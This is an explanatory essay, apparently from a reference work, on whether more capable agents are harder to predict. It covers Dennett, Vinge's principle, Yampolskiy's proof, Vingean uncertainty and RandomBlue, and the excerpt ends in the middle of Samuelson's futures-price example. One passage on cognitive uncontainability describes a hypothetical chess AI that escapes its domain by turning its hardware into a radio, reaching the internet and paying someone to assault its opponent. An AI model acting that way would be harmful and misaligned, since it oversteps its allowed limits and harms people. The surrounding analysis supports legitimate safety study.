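# Is a smarter agent more predictable? Forecasting the behaviour of agents that model the world better than they are modelled

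## What does it mean to say that an agent is predictable?

An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal, a company or a chess program. It is predictable to the extent that someone can work out beforehand what it will do or what will result from its actions. Philosophers, game theorists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how far such prediction is possible. Much of their work concerns whether an agent becomes easier or harder to predict as it grows more intelligent, especially once it understands the world better than whoever is trying to predict it.

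One intuition is that we can predict what an agent will do from its goals. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anybody can tell which way it will go. He was also ready to bet that, if a thousand American mathematicians were asked for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He needed to know nothing about their brains, only that they were competent and wanted to get the answer right. A conflicting intuition is that ingenuity makes an agent hard to predict. A strong chess player finds the move that nobody else at the board had considered, and anyone who could forecast an inventor's next device in detail would already have invented it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observes that people want artificial intelligence partly because they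 hope for outputs they could not have produced themselves.

Each intuition is partly right. Much of the conflict between them comes from calling an agent "predictable" without saying in what respect and to whom.

### Targets, predictors and world models

The target is the agent whose behaviour is in question. The predictor is whoever or whatever makes the forecast, and it may be the target itself. The target uses its world model to work out what would follow from each thing it might do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) formally defines a world model as a set of cause-and-effect mechanisms that yields a probability for every outcome of every available decision. In its account, the target takes the decision that ranks highest under its model. A predictor that knew the model and the target's aims could therefore predict the decision by repeating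 the calculation.

A predictor usually sees only an agent's behaviour, which may fit more than one model of the world. Bellot and colleagues show this with a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease in which blood pressure plays a part. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works. A helps two patients in five, and B helps three in five. Doctors now want to use the system on patients who also take a drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level. Two world models agree on everything observed so far but disagree about these new patients. Under the first, B will help four in five of them and A one in five. Under the second, A will help four in five and B two in five. The system will prescribe B if it has the first model and A if it has the second, and the doctors cannot tell from its record which it has.

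The medical system is thoroughly competent in the setting where people have watched it, so competence alone does not make an agent predictable somewhere new. Predictability also comes in degrees. Bellot and colleagues call a target weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical system is not even weakly predictable, because the observer cannot rule out any decision.

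### What a claim of predictability has to fix

Calling an agent predictable means little unless we specify what the predictor is forecasting, who the predictor is, what information and computing power it has, and whether the agent learns of the prediction before it acts.

Someone predicting a chess program might try to name its next move (action prediction), say who will win (outcome prediction), infer the program's goal, or say in which positions it will blunder. Success at one of these guarantees little about the others. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that nobody can foresee a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech. Yet an observer may be very sure of something less specific, such as that the trader will stay out of utility shares today or that the politician will back the unions in a quarrel with the party.

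An agent can be unreliable and still predictable if its errors follow a regular pattern. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that an agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. The performance of one depends on how winding the road is, so a passenger who knows the route can decide whether to get in. Two others show no pattern that a simple rule could capture. By this standard, a system is perfectly predictable if it always succeeds or always fails.

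The predictor may be a human observer, a separate program trained on the target's record, or the target forecasting its own later behaviour. Its ability to use evidence matters as much as the amount of evidence it has. For example, an opponent's encrypted orders carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans in the classical mathematical sense, which ignores the work of decoding, but they are useless to someone who cannot break the cipher. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure of information that accounts for the predictor's computational limits.

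Disclosure matters because an agent that learns of a prediction can take it into account when deciding what to do. A commuter who was going to take the left fork may take the right one after hearing that a neighbour has bet on the left, even though the neighbour would have won the bet by keeping it secret.

### Keeping score

Suppose the commuter reaches that fork on forty mornings, going left on 28 and right on 12, and three neighbours make secret forecasts. One gives a 70 per cent chance of left every day, and another gives 99 per cent. The third has noticed that the weather matters, and gives 90 per cent on the thirty dry mornings and 10 per cent on the ten wet ones. The commuter goes left on 27 of the dry mornings and one of the wet ones.

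| Forecast of "left" | Hit rate | Gap between stated chance and actual frequency | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every day | 70% | none | 0.61 |
| 99% every day | 70% | 29 points | 1.39 |
| 90% if dry, 10% if wet | 90% | none | 0.33 |

The hit rate is the share of mornings on which the commuter took the option the forecast rated likelier. The first two neighbours have the same hit rate, though one of them is wildly overconfident. Their calibration, the match between stated chances and actual frequencies, differs, but the first neighbour's is as good as that of the third, who knows much more. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from classifiers, warns that a forecaster can achieve good calibration with uninformative probabilities.

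Log loss penalises both faults. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, averaged over all the cases. Lower scores are better. A forecast of certainty that comes true scores 0, and a fifty-fifty forecast scores 0.69 whatever happens. The neighbour who said 99 per cent scores 4.6 on each of the twelve mornings on the right-hand road, which makes the neighbour's overall score poor.

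Log loss also rewards honesty. A neighbour who believes the chance of left is 0.7 but announces a probability q expects a loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.7. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result, is another. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. When two agents are close, which one counts as more predictable may therefore depend on the choice of rule.

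So far the score belongs to the forecaster. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns it into a property of the target by asking for the best score that anyone of a given power could get:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], taken over all predictors p̂ in F_b

Here F_b is the family of predictors that a budget b of data and computing allows, S is a proper scoring rule, v is what happens, and E is the average over cases. The higher Q is, the less predictable the target. Q is undefined without F_b, and for a fixed target it cannot rise as the budget grows. How far it can fall depends on the target. If the commuter had tossed a weighted coin each morning, knowing the weather would not have helped, and nobody could have beaten 0.61 in the long run.

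### The case for "more rational, more predictable"

Dennett gives the best argument that rationality makes an agent easier to predict. He distinguishes three ways to predict a thing. From the physical stance, the predictor applies the laws of nature to the thing's material state. From the design stance, the predictor ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as its maker or evolution designed it to, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, and expect it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

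Dennett's main example is a chess-playing computer. Predicting its moves by tracing the electricity through its circuits is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. By 1971, even the designers could no longer practically follow the program line by line. An opponent can still work out the best move and expect the computer to play it. This seldom yields a single answer, but Dennett reckons that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are reasonable. If there are thirty legal moves and the computer always plays one from a shortlist of six, a predictor that assigns equal probability to those six, rather than to all thirty, cuts its log loss from 3.4 to 1.8 nats.

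The method also takes little calculation. Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone to someone who is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian has to compute every turn and every touch of the brakes to make the same prediction.

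All of this depends on the target being rational. Dennett says that intentional prediction grows more cumbersome and less decisive with each lapse of logic the predictor has to allow for, until the predictor has to give it up and study the target's design instead. So a more rational target should be easier to predict.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number. An agent's score is how much better a predictor does by assuming that the agent pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or its right with equal probability. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best goal-based forecast has a log loss of 0.50, against 0.69 for guessing, and the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always goes to the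 cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the score measures how closely behaviour is tied to a goal, in either direction, and not how well the mouse achieves it.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such numbers show only how well a formal model fits a system, so they cannot objectively measure whether the system has goals. That may be right about goals, but it is a weaker objection to claims about predictability, which are claims about how well some predictor's model fits. Dennett argues that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it then succeeds is an objective fact.

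Dennett recognised a more serious difficulty with the chess example, which is that the predictor has to find the best move in order to expect it. He concedes that his forecast may fail if he is a worse player than the computer, and that the computer's choice may depend on the information it has about him, such as his inability to see four moves ahead. Assuming that an agent is rational narrows the options only for a predictor who can work out what is rational. Vinge's principle is the claim that a less intelligent predictor cannot foresee the exact actions of a more intelligent agent in a field as complicated as chess.

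### A predictor that is too small

The online forum post *more on predicting agents* gives a precise toy example of limited capacity. The target computes its action, a number, from its situation x using a polynomial of degree k. The predictor builds a model of the target by watching it, but can represent only polynomials up to degree j. The predictor can in principle become perfect if j is at least k, but it will be wrong most of the time if j is smaller.

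Suppose the target computes x squared and the predictor can only fit straight lines. The predictor observes that the target outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and the line y = x fits both observations. It then forecasts 3 at x = 3, but the target outputs 9. The predictor now has evidence that its model is wrong but can't correct it, because no straight line passes through all three points. The least-squares line for these points forecasts 18 at x = 6, where the target outputs 36.

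A predictor with enough capacity can still fail if it has too little information. Suppose it can represent parabolas but has seen only the first two answers. Infinitely many curves pass through both points: y = x + c·x(x − 1), for any value of c. The third observation fixes c at 1, and the forecasts are perfect from then on. The post also mentions time as a limit. A predictor that needs an hour to compute what the target will do in a minute is too slow to predict it in practice.

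The post then suggests that calling one agent more intelligent than another might just mean that the first can predict the second and the second cannot predict the first. A reader replied that, by this definition, nothing is smarter than a true random number generator, which is plainly not intelligent. This objection is decisive, because no predictor can do better on a fair coin than a log loss of 0.69 per toss, and the coin has no world model or goals.

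A process can be unpredictable without being random. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that stretches a secret starting number, the seed, into a long stream of digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such generators to distinguish two kinds of unpredictable content, content that looks random to an observer with limited computing power and structure that such an observer could learn. For anyone without the seed, the output of a good generator is nearly all of the first kind. More observation helped the predictor that knew parabolas, but it does not help here because there is almost nothing to learn. Anyone who has the seed can run the program and predict every digit.

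An intelligent agent may sometimes have good reason to randomise, as players of rock, paper, scissors do, but its intelligence then lies in knowing when to randomise. A mouse that chooses between two directions by tossing a coin is as hard to predict as possible, yet it misses the cheese half the time.

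## Can a less capable predictor tell what a more capable agent will do?

A strong chess player seems hard to predict mainly for weaker players, whereas a fair coin is equally hard for everyone to predict. Vinge's principle offers an explanation. It is named after the American science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem when he was still at school. As Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he planned a story in 1962 about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He instead wrote "Bookworm, Run!", about the chimpanzee on which scientists would try the device first, and sold it to *Analog*. Near the end of the story, a general who has just recaptured the escaped chimpanzee objects to using the device on a human, warning that people cannot outthink something that is by definition smarter than they are.

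Vinge never wrote the sequel about the human. He once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors should keep their supermen offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise. An author can easily say that a character is brilliant, but to follow the character closely, the author also has to think of the brilliant plan. Vinge applied the same idea to forecasting in a 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, where he wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" at the point where machines overtake human intelligence.

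### The Deep Blue argument

Vinge's difficulty was about invention, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, turned it into an argument about prediction. His usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose a spectator could name the move Deep Blue would make in any position. The spectator could then play those moves and be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue. So a spectator who is worse at chess than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves.

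*Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes this argument about any smarter opponent. It adds that predicting an opponent's moves perfectly would take more than equal skill at chess, because the predictor would also have to foresee the opponent's mistakes, which is a problem of psychology.

The argument also applies to a program's own makers. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) consider what would have happened if Deep Blue's programmers had entered a move by hand for every position. They would have known exactly what the program would do. But there are far too many positions for this, and the program would have played no better than the programmers, who were not world champions. To build a program that could beat Kasparov, they had to give up being able to predict how it would respond to a particular attack on its king.

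According to *Vinge's Principle*, on the online reference site Arbital, the principle applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play. It does not apply to noughts and crosses, because anyone who knows the basic strategies can play perfectly and a superior intelligence has no better moves to find.

Whether a domain is rich in this sense depends on the predictor. Computers have worked out perfect play in draughts, but a person without a computer cannot reproduce it. Nobody has done the same for chess, and Kasparov has written that nobody ever will. Even a predictor that knows the best play cannot always tell what the next move will be. In noughts and crosses, all nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play well, so a perfect player can start anywhere and another perfect player may be unable to guess where.

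Because of this principle, anyone who builds an agent more capable than themselves, or one that will rewrite its own code, must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will perceive, think or do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduced work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a self-improving system could reason reliably under this restriction. The designer can still try to prove that every action the new agent takes will meet a given condition, which does not require knowing what those actions will be.

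### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the Deep Blue argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. The proof in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
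3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, nobody is. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

The contradiction refutes only the claim that a person can predict every decision a superintelligence makes, because copying its decisions makes someone its equal only if they can copy all of them. A person might still be able to predict nearly all of them. Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability allows for this. He denies that people can predict a superintelligence's actions "precisely and consistently", but accepts that statistical forecasts may do better than chance.

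Yampolskiy later took a more cautious view of the proof. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list it as not fully rigorous and put a question mark against the definition of "superhuman". They observe that the proof relies on an unstated definition. It also does not rule out imperfect forecasts that are precise enough for their purpose, and they ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

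A chess example shows how much prediction the copying argument leaves possible. Suppose a program wins 90 per cent of its games against a certain opponent, each game lasts forty moves a side, and a spectator could win at most 10 per cent against the same opponent by any method. One method is to play whatever they think the program would play. Until their first wrong forecast, their game is identical to one the program would have played, so they must make at least one wrong forecast to lose a game that the program would have won. Since copying must leave them at least 80 percentage points behind the program, at least one of their forty forecasts must be wrong in at least 80 per cent of games.

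One wrong forecast in each of those games would be enough. The spectator would then average 0.8 mistakes per forty moves and be right about 98 per cent of the time. Even if the program always won and the spectator always lost, the argument would show only that the spectator makes at least one mistake per game. Real spectators may mispredict one move in forty or thirty in forty, and we would need data to find out which.

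Because of this ceiling, the proof also does not support Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise should be proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and target. Once the program always wins and the spectator always loses, making the program more intelligent does not increase the number of mistakes the proof guarantees. The rule may still be roughly true in some domains.

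### The argument from world models

Another version of the argument uses concepts from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which agents learn by acting and receiving rewards. An agent's policy is the rule that tells it what to do in each situation. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the agent acts as well as possible, the value of situation s is:

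v*(s) = max over actions a of E[R + γ·v*(s′)]

Here R is the next reward, s′ is the situation that follows, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and E is the average over what might happen. The agent needs a world model to estimate that average. It then takes the action that gives the maximum.

According to the argument, acting well in many complicated situations requires a good world model, so a more intelligent agent has a better one. To predict its actions, an observer must know its situation, its model and the values it derives from the model. A less intelligent observer has a worse model. If that observer could predict the agent perfectly, a worse model would reproduce the results of a better one, which the argument treats as a contradiction. Unlike Yampolskiy's proof, this argument also implies that prediction should get steadily harder as the agent's model improves,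 because the observer has more to capture.

A predictor with a worse model than the agent's can still predict the agent's action, because the agent chooses only one option and most of the detail in its model doesn't affect which one. Suppose the agent values two actions at 10 and 3, and the predictor estimates these values as 7 and 5. The estimates are poor, but they still rank the first action higher. In general, the predictor will name the right action if each of its estimates is off by less than half the gap between the agent's values for its best and second-best options. Here the gap is 7, so errors of 3 and 2 are small enough. If the agent's values had been 6.1 and 5.9, errors only slightly larger than 0.1 could have reversed the ranking.

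A predictor with a worse model than its target is most likely to fail when the target faces a close decision, or when the predictor badly misjudges one of the options. A brilliant queen sacrifice is an example of the second case, because the predictor thinks the move loses the game. As the target's model improves, such cases may become more or less common. For example, a beginner who values pieces wrongly may become easier for a competent player to predict as the beginner's estimates approach the competent player's.

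A predictor can also study the target's past behaviour instead of working from its own model of the world. The policy it needs to learn may be much simpler than the search that produced it. Suppose two players start with twenty-one matches and take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last match wins. The game can go 223,317 ways, and a program that moves first could search through all of them to find its winning moves. An onlooker who watched it play might notice that it always leaves a multiple of four, and could then predict every move without any search.

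The onlooker can now play this game as well as the program, as the Deep Blue argument requires. But they are still worse than the program at discovering strategies, and they may be helpless when it plays a new game. The third step of Yampolskiy's proof, from making the same decisions to being equally smart, therefore works only if the claim is limited to performance in one domain, or if the person can predict the superintelligence in every domain, including those in which nobody has yet seen it act.

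Supporters of the world-model argument might reply that training also rewards speed and economy, so a highly intelligent agent's computations should contain little waste for a predictor to cut out. This is plausible for the agent's thinking as a whole, but less convincing for a particular policy, which may be short even though it took a lot of work to find. Game-playing programs such as Google DeepMind's MuZero rely on this when they train a neural network to predict the moves that a slower search would choose. Still, some policies have no short description that a human could use, and nobody has found a rule for chess as simple as the one for the matches.

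### Predicting a move without understanding it

A predictor may foresee an action without recognising that it is good. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, recounts how human professionals expected a strong Go player to build a visible lead in territory early on. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, did not do this, they thought it was making mistakes. Someone who had studied its earlier games might have learned to expect such moves while still considering them blunders.

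This does not refute the Deep Blue argument, which concerns what a predictor could do. A spectator who knows that the program usually wins can copy its moves without understanding any of them. But if being smart means recognising good decisions as well as making them, it matters for Yampolskiy's proof. It also shows that Dennett's method of working out the best move is not the only way to predict a rational agent.

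Copying also requires a forecast detailed enough to act on. An investor may correctly predict that a chemist will patent a better battery without knowing how to make one. Similarly, someone who can predict a superior agent's actions only in general terms may always be right without coming close to matching the agent's abilities.

### Forced moves and excluded moves

Some situations leave an agent only one sensible action, or only one possible action. If a grandmaster is in check and has only one legal move, a child who knows the rules can predict it with certainty. Vinge's principle therefore has to be about a whole game, or an agent's behaviour across all the situations in a domain, rather than every individual action.

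When a move isn't forced, a weaker player can still rule some things out. Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a very weak player, says he could predict that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn two squares than the pawn in front of his king's knight, and that Kasparov will not allow checkmate on the next turn if he can avoid it. Yudkowsky is much less sure that Kasparov will avoid leaving his queen open to capture, because there might be a reason for the sacrifice that a weak player would miss.

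Similar objections apply to Vinge's opaque wall. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody can make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. Nielsen argued that the laws of physics exclude at least some possibilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents. Neither claimed to be able to predict a superintelligence's next move. They were defending what Bellot and colleagues call weak predictability, which requires only that an observer can rule something out.

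### A predictor with the target's code

Arbital also qualifies the principle by saying that the makers of a superhuman chess program lose the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". Someone with a copy of the program and a similar computer may be able to predict every move by running the copy, if the program does not randomise and its timing does not affect its choices.

A reader of the Arbital article went further and pointed out that a person could in principle do all of Deep Blue's computations on paper. The reader concluded that the program might be faster than people without being more intelligent, and that the principle might not apply to it if there were no time limits.

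A good reply to this is that a person with a copy of Deep Blue, or with unlimited time and paper, can also play chess as well as Deep Blue. If the predictor includes the person's tools and time, it is no longer less capable than the target, and the principle still holds. But then nobody can tell whether the principle applies just by comparing a human with a machine, because a developer who could never beat a program unaided may be able to predict all its moves with a second copy.

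Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, suggest that there is a trade-off between intelligence and predictability. They write that if a less intelligent system can easily predict an agent's actions, the agent is arguably not so intelligent. Judging intelligence this way risks making Vinge's principle true by definition. The program with the matches had to search for its strategy, and it is no less able to find strategies once an onlooker spots the pattern in its moves.

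Having an agent's code does not guarantee that a predictor can tell what it will do, however. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a given output. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why such results do not rule out predicting a particular system. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators, because they only have to analyse the program they are building. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not find this very reassuring about advanced AI, since a highly intelligent system can plausibly carry out any computation. They think its developers therefore have to show that it is one of the predictable cases.

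### What survives of Vinge's principle

A narrower claim survives these objections. If a predictor cannot match the target's performance in a domain, even with all its tools and available time, then it cannot foresee the target's exact action in every possible situation in that domain. At least some of its failures must affect the result, because otherwise it could match the target's performance by taking the actions it predicts.

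The claim holds only if the predictor can tell what the agent would do in every situation. A spectator might predict all of Deep Blue's moves in one match against Kasparov, perhaps because someone had leaked its preparation, and still lose to the next opponent. We also can't infer from the claim how often the predictor will be wrong.

### Cognitive uncontainability

A predictor may be unable to imagine the full range of things its target could do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board.

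A domain can be larger than it appears. A human can consider every possibility in noughts and crosses, so even a perfect player can be contained. Yudkowsky imagines a player that instead uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Its strategies include anything it can do in the real world, and these are much harder to survey than the moves on the board.

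He calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win by using facts that we do not know, so that we would not recognise its strategy as good even if we saw it in advance. His example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces, but a drawing of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them because they would not know the facts that explain why it works. The professionals who failed to recognise AlphaGo's good moves had a milder version of the same problem, since they knew all the rules of Go.

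People disagree about how much of the real world is like this. Yampolskiy collects arguments on both sides from Arbital. Human psychology is complicated, and people have often been surprised by new ways of exploiting it, so a superior agent could probably find more. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. On the other side, some domains seem well understood. Chemists know enough about chemical reactions to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The apparent absence of visitors from other civilisations is weak evidence that even the most powerful agents cannot travel faster than light.

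An agent can also be uncontainable but less competent overall than the people it surprises, because it may search strategies that humans find difficult to explore. Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be understood this way. The converse of Vinge's principle therefore does not hold, and a predictor who fails to foresee a move cannot conclude that the target is smarter. A chess master may fail to foresee a beginner's move because no trained player would consider it, and still win easily.

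## Why can the result be foreseen when the actions cannot?

A predictor who cannot foresee an agent's actions may still be able to foresee their result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines visiting an unfamiliar city and getting a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. At each junction, the passenger can't tell which way the friend will go, but is confident that they will reach the airport. Even without knowing where the journey started, the passenger can predict this from knowing that the friend wants to get them to their flight, plans competently and knows the city.

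Yudkowsky also asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can predict either man's next move only by guessing the best one, so the guess is the same for both. The belief changes only the forecast of the result, in which the weak player gives Kasparov a higher probability of winning.

The more capable an observer thinks an agent is, the less sure they are of its exact actions and the surer they are of the outcome. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. It seems paradoxical because the actions determine the outcome, as the moves do in a chess game. Arbital explores the paradox with a thought experiment about a chess player called RandomBlue.

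### RandomBlue

Suppose an observer playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to every legal move before each of its turns. If there are twenty legal moves and the observer has no idea which is best, they can give each one 5 per cent. The log loss of this forecast is 3.0 whichever move Deep Blue makes.

Now suppose RandomBlue takes Deep Blue's place. It picks each move at random, using the probabilities the observer would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer therefore gives each of the twenty possible next moves a 5 per cent chance, as before, and has the same log loss. But the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue is just making random legal moves.

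An observer who knew more about chess would give sensible moves higher probabilities, so their RandomBlue would play better. They could still expect to beat it, because they always play the best move they can find and RandomBlue plays that move only some of the time. If the observer gives Deep Blue a 1 per cent chance on each turn of making what looks like a terrible move, RandomBlue has about a one in three chance of making at least one in a forty-move game.

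### Why the observer can hold both beliefs

The laws of probability seem to rule this out. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

The probability of a particular game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the probability of a win is the sum of these products over all winning games. So if two players have the same move probabilities in every position, they must have the same chance of beating a given opponent. A logically omniscient observer, who knew every consequence of their own beliefs, would not expect opposite results from Deep Blue and RandomBlue.

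No real observer can do this sum for chess, but it is easy for the game with twenty-one matches. Suppose an onlooker has seen the program win every time it moved first, but has not noticed that it always leaves a multiple of four. The onlooker gives each of the program's three options (taking one, two or three matches) a probability of one third, but is nearly certain that it will win again. A lottery that chose moves with those probabilities would have a 1 in 729 chance of beating an opponent who exploits every mistake and leaves three matches at the end, because it would have to pick the one correct number six times running.

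The onlooker's beliefs about the moves and about the result are therefore inconsistent. If they did the multiplication, they would realise that their move forecasts were missing something and could look for the pattern. A chess player's beliefs about Deep Blue are inconsistent in the same way, but the player cannot resolve the inconsistency by calculation.

The airport passenger's beliefs are consistent. The passenger doesn't know which turns lead to the airport, so they couldn't work out where the car will end up even from a full list of the friend's turns. A chess observer, by contrast, knows all the rules but not everything that follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe a stronger player as someone who knows more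 truths about the possible games of chess.

### What a surprising move reveals

When Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, the observer expects to do worse in the rest of the game than they had expected before the move. When RandomBlue makes the same move, they expect to win sooner. Arbital explains the difference by how the two players choose. Deep Blue plays a move only if it estimates that no other move gives it a better chance of winning. If it rejects the move the observer expected, either that move was worse than the observer thought or the one it chose was better. When the chosen move had looked bad, the likelier explanation is that it is much better than it looked, because Deep Blue chose it over every alternative.

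For example, suppose the observer thinks that Deep Blue has only two moves worth considering. A quiet move gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning. A queen sacrifice would probably leave it with a 10 per cent chance, but the observer allows a 5 per cent chance that the sacrifice starts a combination they cannot see, which would win 95 per cent of the time. Deep Blue can calculate whether the combination exists and will sacrifice only if it does. The observer therefore gives the sacrifice a probability of 5 per cent, and puts Deep Blue's overall chance of winning at 62 per cent. If Deep Blue does sacrifice its queen, the observer raises that estimate to 95 per cent.

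Suppose a lottery with the same probabilities chooses this one move, and Deep Blue plays the rest of the game. The lottery also picks the sacrifice 5 per cent of the time, but it is no more likely to pick it when the combination exists. Before the draw, the observer puts Deep Blue's chance of winning at 58 per cent. If the lottery picks the sacrifice, the estimate falls to 14 per cent.

The observer needs some independent reason to think that the target is strong, such as a record of victories.

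### Pinballs, coins and thermostats

Several readers of *Belief in Intelligence* replied that it is common to know the end of a process without knowing the steps. This is true even of objects with no intelligence. A pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, but the ball ends up in the hole at the bottom. In a later discussion, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, another reader pointed out that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, though many tosses will come out close to half heads. A hundred tosses, for instance, have a 96 per cent chance of giving between forty and sixty heads.

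One reader answered the pinball example well by pointing out that if we knew the probability of the ball bouncing left or right at every point, we could work out from that alone that it would reach the bottom. The same is true of the coin. But an observer can't tell from their probabilities for Kasparov's moves that he will win. They also have to know that he is trying to. RandomBlue tests this difference, because replacing Kasparov with a lottery that has the same probabilities completely changes the result, while replacing the coin with one doesn't.

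A thermostat is a more difficult case. If someone sets it to 20°C, an observer can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Switching the heating on at random, as often as the observer expected, would let the room get too hot or too cold. The thermostat therefore passes the RandomBlue test even though it is much simpler than anyone watching it.

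An outcome can be more predictable than the actions that produce it when a system keeps correcting its course towards a target, even if the system is not intelligent. Intelligence allows the system to overcome a wider range of obstacles. A thermostat cannot do anything about a broken boiler, but a competent caretaker can borrow electric heaters, so someone who knows the caretaker may expect a warm room without knowing how the caretaker will heat it.

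### Samuelson's theorem

Economists have found something similar in markets, where prices become harder to forecast as traders get better at forecasting. Paul Samuelson proved a version of this in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, for futures contracts, which fix a price now for a commodity to be delivered later. Delcey sets out the steps of the argument in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*.

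On the contract's last day, its price must equal the commodity's ordinary market price, P, because traders would otherwise exploit the difference. Before then, Samuelson assumes that competition drives the futures price to the average value of P that traders expect, given the information they have at the time:

Yₜ = E[P | Iₜ]

Here Yₜ is the futures price at time t, and Iₜ is the information available then. Tomorrow's price will be tomorrow's estimate of the same quantity. By a general law of probability, if we average all the estimates we might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely we are to hold each, we get the estimate we hold today. Therefore:

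E[Yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = Yₜ

A sequence of prices that meets this condition is called a martingale. For example, traders might buy and sell a contract for wheat to be delivered at harvest. In June, they will learn whether the summer will be dry or wet.

| News in June | Chance | Price at harvest | Futures price in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry summer | 1/3 | 180 or 100, equally likely | 140 |
| Wet summer | 2/3 | 100 or 60, equally likely | 80 |

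Today's price is 1/3 × 140 + 2/3 × 80 = 100. In June, it will rise by 40 or fall by 20, and the average change is zero. At harvest, it will rise or fall by 40 after a dry summer, or by 20 after a wet one, and the average change is again zero. If traders had expected an average June price of 110, they would have bought contracts today until the price reached 110, leaving no rise to predict. (This ignores interest.)

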